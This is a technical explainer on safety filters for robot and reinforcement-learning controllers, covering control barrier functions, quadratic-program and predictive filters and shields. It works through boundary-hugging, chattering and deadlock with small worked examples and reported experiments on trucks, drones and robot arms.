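# Boundary-hugging, chattering and deadlock in agents controlled through safety filters

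## What a safety filter does and what it guarantees

A safety filter is software that checks each action a controller proposes before it reaches the machine. It passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action. Engineers use such filters in aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots and robot arms. The filter guarantees only that the machine stays within a permitted region of states, so it can work correctly while the machine behaves badly. The machine may stay at the edge of that region (boundary-hugging). The action sent to the motors may switch rapidly back and forth as the controller and filter counteract each other (chattering). The machine may also stop permanently short of its goal because the filter keeps overriding the controller's attempts to continue (deadlock).

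### The loop

At every control cycle, the nominal controller, which pursues the task, reads the system's state (its position, its speed and whatever else determines what it can do next) and proposes an action. The filter takes the state and the proposed action and outputs the executed action. The system moves, and its new state goes back to the controller and the filter. The correction is the difference between the executed and the proposed action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the filter two aims in strict order: keep the system safe and, subject to that, stay as close to the proposed action as possible.

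*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the many designs and identifies the same three parts in all of them: a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention rule that changes it if necessary, and a fallback policy that could keep the system safe from then on. The filter only has to preserve the option of using the fallback, which may never run.

Learned controllers are the main reason for the current interest in safety filters. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward signal) is usually a neural network, which is often too complex to prove safe. Engineers can instead put a filter behind the policy and verify the filter. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy proposes, so they need not repeat it when the policy changes. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe the result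 as a system on which any reinforcement learning algorithm can run unmodified, even if it makes mistakes.

In the ideal case, this division of labour does not reduce task performance. Hsu and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which blocks only those actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest possible safe set. They show that the best task policy acting through this filter performs as well as the best policy that respects safety by its own design. The result requires a perfect filter, which nobody can compute for most robots of practical interest, and a policy that is the best one *for the filtered system*. Designers can train policies with the filter in place, but the result does not cover a controller designed without the filter in mind.

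### Safe sets and the barrier condition

A safety filter has to work with the set of states from which the system can keep avoiding violations, which is smaller than the set of states that violate no constraint now. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but cannot brake in time. The smaller set, called the safe set, is usually defined by a function h of the state x. It contains all x with h(x) ≥ 0, and its edge is where h(x) = 0. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves, which depends on the controller as well as the system.

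Most of the theory assumes a known model in which the action u enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is that rate when the action u is zero, and g describes how u changes it. The rate of change of h is ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h, which points in the direction h increases fastest.

Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the edge, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the edge. That settles what must happen at the edge but gives no guidance on the way there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the now standard extension to the whole set, the barrier condition:

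ḣ ≥ −αh(x)

The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some available action meets this condition. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh, but the linear version is enough here.) Any controller that meets the condition everywhere and varies continuously with the state makes the safe set forward invariant. If the condition also holds outside the set, where h is negative, it forces h to rise, so a system that noise has pushed out of the safe set moves back toward it.

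The gain α sets how fast the system may approach the edge. If the condition holds from time 0, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). After one second, this lower bound is about 37 percent of h(0) when α = 1 per second and less than 0.005 percent when α = 10 per second. Raising the gain therefore loosens the condition inside the safe set, and the filter intervenes later and closer to the edge. At the edge, h is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 for any gain.

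### The quadratic program and its solution

Many actions may meet the barrier condition. The standard filter picks the one closest to the proposal, which we can write as k(x), by solving a small optimization at each state:

minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program (QP), which a computer can solve in real time. If the actuators have no limits, the solution also has a one-line formula, which most of the later analysis uses.

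Write the executed action as k(x) + v, so that v is the correction. Define two quantities:

η(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)k(x)) + αh(x)

b(x) = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x)

The number η is the margin by which the proposal meets the barrier condition, and it is negative if the proposal fails. The vector b points in the direction in action space that raises h fastest. The constraint becomes η + b·v ≥ 0, and the filter must find the shortest v that meets it.

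If η ≥ 0, then v = 0 already works, and nothing is shorter than zero. If η < 0, the correction has to supply b·v ≥ −η. Since b·v is never larger than ‖b‖‖v‖, the correction must have length at least −η/‖b‖, and it reaches that minimum only by pointing exactly along b. Hence

v = 0 if η ≥ 0, and v = −ηb/‖b‖² if η < 0.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, use a version that lets the designer weight some components of the action more than others. When b = 0, the action has no influence on ḣ, but a valid barrier function guarantees η ≥ 0 at such states, so no correction is needed.

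When the filter is active, meaning that it changes the proposal, the barrier condition holds with equality, so the filter adds no safety beyond the minimum. It changes the proposal only in the direction that raises h and leaves every other component alone. The goal enters the formula only through the proposal k(x).

The guarantee holds only if the model is right and h is a true barrier function, and Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal method for constructing one. The condition also has to hold at every instant. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* that this would mean solving the QP infinitely fast, whereas a real filter solves it at intervals and holds the resulting control input constant in between. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error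 bounds, corrections the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

### Other kinds of filter

Predictive safety filters replace the explicit function h with a plan. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's design, the filter searches at each step for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must respect all limits on states and actions and end after a fixed number of steps in a terminal region known to be safe. If the filter finds such a sequence, it executes the first action. Otherwise, it follows the rest of an earlier plan, which leads to the terminal region. The method needs a model, a terminal region with a controller that works there, and enough computing power to plan online. With an exact model, it guarantees that the system will always respect its limits. With an uncertain model, this guarantee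 holds with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the method does not guarantee good control.

On/off filters hand over control completely to a backup controller. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a working example. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes one common version of this kind of filter, model predictive shielding. The filter simulates the nominal controller for one update interval and the backup controller after that. If the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in a known safe region, the nominal controller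 keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over. The method needs a model, a backup controller and a region that the backup can hold, and it guarantees safety from any starting state from which the backup works. It is often more cautious than necessary, because it tests whether the backup would succeed, not whether the nominal controller would stay safe by itself.

Another on/off design computes the largest safe set directly, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and switches only at the edge of that set. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Learned approximations can handle more. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies them to a robot hand and compares abrupt switching with a smoother, barrier-type correction. However, a filter that relies only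 on a neural network's estimate of safety does not have the kind of guarantee described above.

Shields do the same for agents that choose from a finite list of actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game against the environment. Given a simplified model of the environment and a formal safety rule, an algorithm works out in advance which actions could let the environment force a violation, and the shield forbids exactly those. In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. The shield is guaranteed to enforce the safety rule and to interfere as little as possible, both relative to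 the simplified model. Later shields tolerate some risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action if the chance of staying safe over a set number of steps can still exceed a threshold. They learn the transition probabilities during training but need to know beforehand which transitions are possible. They warn that an overly cautious shield can block the exploration needed to make it less cautious.

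Nearly all these designs apply an abrupt rule, leaving a proposed action unchanged if it passes the test and replacing it if it fails. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) includes the QP filter among them, since projecting an action onto the set of safe actions also replaces it. However, the QP's correction grows from zero as η falls below zero, while an on/off filter can jump from full throttle to full braking.

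### Safety without progress

Computer scientists have distinguished safety from liveness since Leslie Lamport's work on program correctness in 1977. Safety means that bad things never happen. Liveness, or progress, means that good things eventually happen, and neither property implies the other. Ames and colleagues explain that in control theory, forward invariance is a safety property and convergence to a goal is a liveness property.

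A robot can meet a safety guarantee without ever moving. Hsu and colleagues observe that in a static environment the set of all collision-free positions at rest is a valid safe set, because the robot can stay in it forever by standing still, though it then does nothing useful. The barrier condition also permits a standstill anywhere in the safe set, including the edge, because ḣ = 0 for a machine at rest among fixed obstacles and 0 ≥ −αh holds throughout the set. Hsu and colleagues recall a milder case from practice, in which prototype self-driving cars took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic.

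A good nominal controller often supplies the progress that the filter does not, but none of the theorems above guarantees this. Mestres and colleagues start from a controller that would bring the system to its goal from any state, and show that adding a filter can destroy this property, in some cases by creating new rest points. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield "cannot deadlock", but this means only that at least one action always remains open, not that the task gets done. Designers who want progress have to specify it as a separate requirement. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds convergence guarantees to predictive filters, and *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) treats liveness as a filtering problem of its own.

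### Two small examples

Two systems simple enough to analyze by hand show much of what can go wrong. In both, the action is the velocity, so the machine has no momentum and can stop instantly.

The first is a point on a line, moving toward a wall. Its position is x, it starts at x = 0, and the wall stands at x = 1. The nominal controller always proposes the same speed s > 0 toward the wall, as it might if its goal lay on the other side. With h(x) = 1 − x, the barrier condition becomes

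u ≤ α(1 − x)

which is a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance.

The second is a point in a plane with a disc-shaped obstacle between it and its goal. The position is p, the goal is the origin, and the nominal controller proposes u = −p, which heads straight for the goal and slows down on arrival. Without an obstacle this works from every starting point. The disc has radius 1 and its centre c lies at (2, 0), and the point starts on the far side, near (4, 0). With h(p) = ‖p − c‖² − 1, the barrier condition is

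2(p − c)·u ≥ −α(‖p − c‖² − 1)

The condition limits only how fast the point may approach the centre of the disc. It permits any amount of sideways motion but does not require any.

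## Staying at the edge of the safe set

A filtered system can meet the barrier condition indefinitely while it stays very close to the boundary, h = 0. This behaviour is called boundary-hugging. A system hugs the boundary if, over a long run, h is below a stated margin for a high share of the time and the filter is also active for a high share of the time.

How often the filter is active and how close the agent stays to the edge can each mislead when reported alone. A filter with a low gain intervenes far from the edge, so it can be active most of the time while h stays large. A policy can also stay close to the edge without activating the filter, because its proposed actions already meet the barrier condition. Papers need to state the margin with the result, since the scale of h depends on how the designer wrote the function.

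Experimenters usually report measures similar to these two numbers. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the fraction of steps on which the correction exceeds a small tolerance, and records the lowest h in each episode. The lowest h doesn't show whether the agent was near the boundary briefly or for a long time. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports the minimum clearance and the percentage of modified commands. That percentage includes commands clipped by the acceleration limit, so it can overstate how often the filter acted.

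### The wall, worked through

In the wall example, let the controller always propose u = 1 and let α = 2. The barrier condition is then u ≤ 2(1 − x). At the start the limit is 2, and the proposal passes. The limit falls to 1 at x = 0.5, which the point reaches at t = 0.5. From then on the filter executes u = 2(1 − x) = 2h, so ḣ = −2h and

h(t) = 0.5e^(−2(t − 0.5))

The distance to the wall, h, halves about every 0.35 time units and reaches 0.01 near t = 2.46. Over the first 10 time units, the filter is active for 95 percent of the run and h is below 0.01 for about 75 percent. Both shares approach 100 percent as the run gets longer.

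Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, uses the barrier condition to bound how long such an approach takes. For a general function α(h), the time h needs to fall from h₀ to a threshold ε is at least the integral of 1/α(s) from ε to h₀. With α(s) = 2s, h₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is ½ ln 50, or about 1.96. Adding the first 0.5 gives the 2.46 above. The integral grows without bound as ε goes to zero, so the point keeps approaching the wall but never reaches it. A function that is steeper near zero, such as √s, would let it arrive in finite time.

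### Three situations that look alike

Quite different situations can produce high values on both measures. In this example, the wall and the gain stay the same, but the controller aims at a goal and proposes a speed of four times the remaining distance, up to a maximum of 1.

| Goal | Filter active | h at the end | Correction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.9, short of the wall | from t = 0.5 to t = 0.96 | 0.1 | 0 |
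| x = 1, on the wall | from t = 0.5 on | approaches 0 | shrinks to 0 |
| x = 2, beyond the wall | from t = 0.5 on | approaches 0 | grows to 1 |

When the goal is at 0.9, the filter slows the point at first. The controller's commanded speed soon falls below the limit, so the filter stops intervening and the point reaches the goal. When the goal is on the wall, the best safe position is the edge itself, so a system that stays there is doing its task. When the goal is beyond the wall, the controller keeps commanding full speed, and the filter cancels nearly all of it.

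The point follows the same path whether the goal lies on the wall or beyond it. Its h and the filter's activity are identical at every moment, so the two defining measurements can't distinguish the cases. The size of the correction does differ, so it is worth recording too. If the correction stays large while the machine barely moves, the controller is still commanding motion that the filter blocks.

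### When the optimum lies on the edge

Optimization theory gives a test for whether the edge is the right place to be. Suppose the task is to choose a state x that makes some measure of performance J(x) as large as possible, subject to h(x) ≥ 0. Under standard regularity conditions, there is a number λ ≥ 0 at the best point such that

∇J(x) + λ∇h(x) = 0 and λh(x) = 0

The number λ is the rate at which the best achievable J would rise if the limit moved outward a little. The equation λh = 0, called complementary slackness, means that λ can be positive only if the constraint binds, with the optimum on the edge of the safe set. If the optimum is inside the edge (h > 0), λ is zero and a slightly looser limit would not improve J.

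For the wall at x = 1, let J(x) = −½(x − goal)². If the goal is at 0.9, the optimum is also at 0.9 and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is zero. Moving the goal to 2 puts the optimum at the wall, with a multiplier of 1. In the borderline case, where the goal is exactly on the wall, the optimum is on the edge but the multiplier is still zero.

The filter has its own Lagrange multiplier, which is different from the multiplier on the safety constraint in the optimization problem. In the formula for the correction, v = −ηb/‖b‖², the factor −η/‖b‖² is the multiplier on the barrier condition. It is positive whenever the proposal fails the condition, including at states far inside the safe set, so an active filter doesn't imply that the best behaviour lies on the edge. The two multipliers coincide in the simple case where the action is the velocity and the controller proposes ∇J. A filtered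 system at rest on the edge then satisfies ∇J + λ∇h = 0, with λ equal to the filter's multiplier. These conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so the system can also come to rest at a poor point that meets them.

A version of the same result holds for whole policies in reinforcement learning. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that maximizes expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. They prove that if some policy meets the limit, but no policy with the highest unconstrained reward does, then every best permitted policy has an expected total cost exactly equal to the limit. If a best permitted policy were below the limit, one could mix in a small share of an unconstrained optimum's behaviour. Reward and cost are both linear in how often the agent visits each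 state and takes each action, so the mixture would earn more reward and, for a small enough share, stay within the limit, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was best.

The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions and all stationary policies. It concerns an average over runs, not h at a given moment, so an agent that uses its whole budget may be far from any hazard most of the time. Fan and colleagues also show that a policy inside the budget doesn't always lose reward by staying there. To first order, using the spare budget raises reward when the changes that raise reward also tend to raise cost. In a simulated navigation task, the only one they tested, their boundary-seeking method earned the highest reward, while two other methods settled well inside the limit.

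In other tasks the constraint barely reduces the return. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* reports a cart-pole balancing task in which an unfiltered learned policy spent 23 percent of its steps outside the safe set and earned an average return of 88.5. The filtered version never left the set and earned 88.6.

### A push that the model leaves out

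So far the filter's model has been exact. Now add a drift of 0.1 toward the wall that the model doesn't include, so that ẋ = u + 0.1. The filter still executes u = αh, which gives

ḣ = −αh − 0.1

and h settles where the right side is zero, at h = −0.1/α. With α = 2 this is −0.05. The point crosses the wall at about t = 1.65 and comes to rest 0.05 beyond it, where the filter commands a retreat at speed 0.1 that just cancels the drift. The filter solves its quadratic program correctly the whole time.

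*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows in general that, under a bounded disturbance, a suitable controller keeps invariant a set somewhat larger than the safe set, and that the excess shrinks with the disturbance. A system that hugs the boundary has no margin, so even a small steady push takes it outside the safe set, while the same push would hardly affect a system deep inside.

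A higher gain reduces the excess. With α = 10 the point settles at h = −0.01, five times closer to the wall than before, but braking starts later and has to be harder. Without the drift, the filter now first intervenes at x = 0.9. From there it sets u = αh, so the required deceleration is αu, which is 10 at the moment of intervention instead of 2. A machine that approaches at speed s with a maximum deceleration a can follow such a command only if αs ≤ a. If its brakes are too weak, the gap between commanded and actual motion becomes a new disturbance, possibly larger than the one the gain was meant to suppress. A high gain also multiplies measurement error, since an error e in h changes the commanded speed by αe, and it can cause overshoot if the filter updates only at intervals.

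### Is hugging a fault?

Staying at the edge of the safe set is hard to fault if the model and the constraint are exact. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter built on the largest set of states from which safety can be maintained allows every policy that stays safe from all starting states in the set. Extra distance from the edge then adds no safety, and it reduces performance wherever relaxing the constraint would improve it.

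The same analysis also proves that once an agent is outside the largest safe set, no stationary policy can guarantee that it stays safe. A small error at the edge of that set can therefore put the agent in a state with no guaranteed recovery. A designer who chooses a smaller set gives up some performance, but an agent that leaves the smaller set may still be able to return.

A test by Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, illustrates how large these errors can be. They put a barrier filter on a full-size truck without a trailer, which followed a vehicle that braked hard from 16 metres per second. The function h was the actual following distance minus the minimum safe distance at the current speeds. The filter kept h above zero in simulation, but on the road h fell below zero consistently from run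 to run. The truck's real acceleration lagged behind the commanded acceleration and differed from it by up to about 4 metres per second squared. When Alan and colleagues added the recorded discrepancy to the simulation, h fell below zero there too.

Filtered agents also still collide in crowded simulations. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), adding a barrier filter cut the collision rate among 20 obstacles from 19.4 to 10.8 percent for one learned policy and from 15.6 to 9.8 percent for another. For the remaining collisions, the paper points to limited actuators, conflicts between simultaneous constraints, and the gap between continuous-time theory and a computer that acts in steps.

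A filter that corrects as little as possible can leave itself too little room to keep the system safe later. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a predictive filter on a simulated cart-pole whose controller tracked a reference with peaks right at the safety limit. At one noise level, the system broke its constraints on 68 percent of steps with the filter and 23 percent without it. With more noise, the filter's optimization problem had no solution. Yin and colleagues argue that a filter that looks only a few steps ahead and changes little now can let the system drift into states that the filter can't rescue it from later. The filter's use of a linear approximation to plan for a nonlinear system may also have contributed. Their alternative, a filter trained on its results over whole episodes, had no violations at the lower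 noise level and made less than a third of the total correction.

The arguments for and against boundary-hugging are mathematically compatible. They rest on different assumptions about how accurate the model and h are, and on physical machines the evidence favours keeping some margin from the boundary. Errors in h are a further concern because an optimizer may favour the states where h is wrong.

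### Margins and their cost

The simplest reserve is a safety margin m, with the filter enforcing the barrier condition for h − m instead of h. For the wall with α = 2 and a drift of 0.1, a margin of 0.05 is just enough, and the point settles at h = 0. Without the drift, the point stops 0.05 short of the wall, so it cannot get from its start to any goal between x = 0.95 and the wall.

A robust barrier condition builds the reserve into the required rate of change. The version that Alan and colleagues use is

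ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖b‖²/ε

where ε is a positive number that the designer picks and ḣ is the rate that the model predicts. A disturbance of size at most δ, added to the action, can lower the true ḣ by up to ‖b‖δ. The extra term ‖b‖²/ε offsets some or all of this loss, and whatever the value of ‖b‖, the net loss is never more than εδ²/4. With a constant ε, the system therefore keeps h at or above −εδ²/(4α). A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee and makes the filter intervene earlier.

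A constant ε makes the filter cautious everywhere, even far from the edge. Alan and colleagues therefore let ε grow with h, as ε₀e^(λh), where λ sets how quickly the extra caution fades with distance. They assumed a disturbance of at most 4.5 metres per second squared and tried nine settings on the truck, four of which appear below. The last column gives the increase in following distance before the braking, when the intended distance was 25 metres.

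| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lower limit on h (m) | Lowest h measured (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 | 22.09 | 25.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 | 0.35 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 | 1.02 | 4.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 | −1.27 | 2.22 |

The most cautious setting roughly doubled the following distance. Two settings kept the truck safe with less than 5 metres of extra distance, but with a constant ε the formal guarantee was almost meaningless, since it allowed h to fall to −202.5 metres. Of the four settings, the one with the strongest guarantee was the only one in which the truck broke the original limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how far h can fall below zero but doesn't ensure that h stays above zero.

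A filter that is too robust can keep the agent from completing its task. *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares filters whose models are wrong. The agent stayed safe in 46 percent of runs with a plain barrier filter and in all runs with a robust one, but it never reached the goal with either. With a filter that estimated the true dynamics during the run, it stayed safe and reached the goal every time. Its median closest approach to an obstacle was then 16.7 centimetres, compared with 15.2 for a filter that knew the true dynamics. A more accurate model can therefore replace much of the safety margin.

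Designers can also set the margin from data. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate h for a simulated racing car and tested it on states not used in training. With no margin, the network classified 1.70 percent of the unsafe states near obstacles as safe. A margin of 0.1 cut this to 0.076 percent and a margin of 0.2 cut it to zero, so they used 0.2. They also found that a fixed distance around an obstacle is a poor guide to safety at high speed. A collision was already unavoidable in 0.34 percent of the sampled collision-free states below 1 metre per second, and in 4.37 percent of those above 4 metres per second.

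Predictive filters need a margin that grows along the plan, because prediction errors accumulate. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a widening tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and tighten the limits at each later step to make room for it. As a result, the filter rejects some actions that would have been safe.

In a flight test reported in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), a drone used up most of its safety margin. The filter should in theory have kept the drone's centre at least 0.35 metres from obstacles, and the drone's radius was 0.22 metres. In one of three runs, the barrier function h dipped briefly below zero and the distance fell to 0.25 metres, which left 3 centimetres between the drone and the obstacle.

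### Distances measured behind learned policies

In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) report the most detailed measurements on a physical robot. They placed a ball of radius 5 centimetres in the way of a robot arm that had learned three tasks from demonstrations. They compared two barrier filters on the same policies, one using the current distance to the ball and the other using the smallest distance that would occur if the policy continued without correction.

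| Task | Filter | Path along the obstacle (cm) | Time active (%) | First correction before closest approach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle to shelf | current distance | 34.8 | 9.5 | 0.11 |
| | predicted distance | 13.6 | 6.7 | 2.12 |
| Pouring | current distance | 42.4 | 32.2 | 0.12 |
| | predicted distance | 34.4 | 23.9 | 1.11 |
| Laying down a plate | current distance | 33.3 | 13.9 | 0.12 |
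| | predicted distance | 20.9 | 20.5 | 0.86 |

No run ended in a collision. The filter that used the current distance acted about a tenth of a second before the closest approach, braked hard and then slid along the obstacle for a third of a metre or more. In the pouring task, its commands were also about four times as jerky. The filter that looked ahead slid a shorter distance along the obstacle in all three tasks. In the task with the plate, it was also active for more of the time, so a study that reported only filter activity would have wrongly concluded that it hugged the obstacle more.

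Training can also reduce the need for correction. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) computed how much a barrier filter would have changed the actions of simulated self-driving vehicles, without applying the changes. The correction was 1.3 percent for the best policy trained with the barrier condition, compared with 10.0 percent for the best policy trained with a simpler measure based on distance and 1.9 percent for the best one trained with a simpler measure based on time to collision. A low figure means that the policy rarely produces actions the filter would change, but it doesn't show how close the vehicles came to the edge of the safe set.

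A run that a filter saves from crashing can stall instead of finishing, as in Vamsi and colleagues' tests of a racing car. On 200 cluttered tracks at 4 metres per second, a conventional planner without a filter crashed or left the track 12 times and stalled 20 times. With the filter, it had no crashes and 31 stalls, so it finished only one more track than before. A learned policy trained only on an empty track crashed once and stalled 44 times with the same filter.

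## Rapid switching between proposed and corrected actions

A filtered machine near the edge of the safe set may also shake because of chattering, a rapid alternation of the executed action that occurs when the controller and the filter work against each other. The controller pushes the machine toward the edge, the filter stops it or sends it back, the filter accepts the controller's next proposal, and the cycle repeats within a few updates. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) describe an input that oscillates between the controller's proposal, when that is safe, and a corrected input when it is not.

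Chattering degrades performance and wears out actuators. It can also weaken the safety guarantee, which depends on a model and a bound on the model's error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers may have fitted both to data without such rapid input changes.

### Telling chattering from noise and slow oscillation

Sensor noise also makes the executed action jitter, even when the controller and the filter do not conflict. In the wall example, the gain multiplies any error in the measured h. The jitter is worse for machines whose action affects only a higher derivative of h, because the filter must then differentiate h several times and each differentiation amplifies fast fluctuations. Malik shows that if the action first appears in the nth derivative, the gain from noise to action grows with the nth power of the noise frequency. Malik also calls this jitter chattering, although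 it has a different source. Repeating a simulation with exact measurements distinguishes the two, since any alternation between controller and filter continues after the jitter from noise disappears.

Boundary-hugging and chattering can also occur together. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations in the state can turn the safety constraint on and off repeatedly.

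Smoothing the measurements reduces the jitter but delays the filter. Suppose the filter in the wall example has a gain of α = 10 and uses an exponential average of the measured distance with a time constant of 0.05. While the point approaches at speed 1, the average is 0.05 too high, so the filter first intervenes at a true distance of 0.05 instead of 0.1. The point then crosses the wall by about 0.01 before it turns back. Malik proves that this kind of delay can let a system leave the safe set while the smoothed h is still positive. His alternative smooths only the part of the barrier condition that does not contain the action, so the filter can still respond at once. It also limits how far the system can go past the edge. In simulations of a third-order system, this method cut the total variation of the action (the summed size of all its changes) by over 99 percent compared with conventional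 barrier methods, and every run stayed safe.

The period of chattering usually depends on how often the filter updates, so halving the update interval makes the alternation about twice as fast. The machine's own dynamics set the period of a slow oscillation, which would continue even if the filter updated infinitely fast. A later section covers these limit cycles.

Before 2023, papers mostly described chattering in words or showed it in plots. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed measuring it by the norm of the input's rate of change. They divide each change in the executed action by the step length, square the results, add them up over the run, and take the square root. They also record the largest correction, which indicates jerky motion, and the number and overall size of the corrections. The input-rate norm depends on the step length and the duration of the run, so only runs that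 share both can be compared fairly. It also needs the unfiltered controller's value as a baseline, because some controllers are jerky without any filter.

### Why the ideal quadratic program does not chatter

An ideal filter solves its quadratic program at every instant, with exact measurements. Its correction grows from zero as the margin η falls below zero, so the executed action changes continuously with the state wherever b (the direction in action space that raises h fastest) is nonzero. In the wall example, the executed speed falls smoothly from 1 toward 0 and never changes sign.

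*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a version of this for filters that use the smallest safe action. If b is nonzero at every state, the output is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any given state it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Mestres and colleagues use a less restrictive condition, a strict CBF, for which some action always satisfies the barrier condition with a margin. Where b = 0, the action has no effect on ḣ, so the margin must exist for every action, and η is positive whatever the controller proposes. η is also positive at all nearby states, so the filter makes no correction there and does not divide by a value of ‖b‖² close to zero.

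This argument covers a single barrier condition. Designers often add more constraints, for example to make the system converge to its goal. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, cite a counterexample by Robinson in which the objective and constraints are smooth, the objective is strongly convex and the feasible set has an interior, but the solution is not locally Lipschitz. A filter with several constraints therefore needs its own proof. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a design that guarantees a limit on how fast the input varies, even when a computer solves the program only at intervals.

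If a filtered system chatters without sensor noise, it usually departs from this ideal in some way. The filter may switch controllers abruptly, hold each action for too long or minimize only the next correction, or the system may have reached a state where b is zero.

### Handing control over and back

An on/off filter replaces the whole action at once. Suppose the filter in the wall example passes the proposed action while h > 0 and otherwise commands a retreat at speed 1. Once the point reaches the wall, its velocity alternates between 1 and −1 at every update. Faster updates reduce the swings in position, but the velocity still jumps by 2 each time, and does so more often.

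The velocity can jump without chattering. If an ideal filter stopped the point at the wall instead of sending it back, the velocity would jump once, from 1 to 0, and stay at 0. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés discuss controllers of this type, which remove only the part of the motion that would leave the safe set. These controllers are discontinuous, but if the set is convex, the motion is still well defined and stays inside. The retreating filter chatters because it returns the point to states where it accepts the same proposal again.

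In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues compared abrupt and gradual filters that used the same computed safe set. One switched at the set's edge to a backup controller that steers away from danger as hard as the actuators allow. Another also waited until the edge, but then looked for actions that would keep the system on the edge and chose the one closest to the proposed action. A third applied a barrier-type condition everywhere, so it began to slow the system's approach to the edge earlier.

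On a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles, the switching filter made the commands jump to the limits of the actuators, while both alternatives produced smoother commands. The two filters that intervened only at the edge of the safe set also let the blimp slightly enter the obstacles, because the simulation advanced in steps and stored the safe set on a grid. The barrier-type filter kept the blimp away from the obstacles throughout. In a test on a small wheeled robot, Borquez and colleagues therefore made those two filters intervene a little before the edge, and neither allowed a collision. The switching filter made the robot turn as sharply as possible, with high-energy inputs. Lowering the barrier-type filter's gain from 2 to 0.5 kept the robot further from the obstacles but made its commands jerkier and increased their energy use.

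Designers who want to keep an on/off filter can delay the return of control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does this for Simplex, a widely used on/off design with a verified backup. It sets a dwell time, the minimum period for which the backup keeps control. A less strict version sets a minimum only for the average time between switches, so some switches can still follow each other quickly. In the wall example, a dwell time of 0.5 would make the point retreat by 0.5 before it could approach again. This would replace the chattering with a slow back-and-forth movement.

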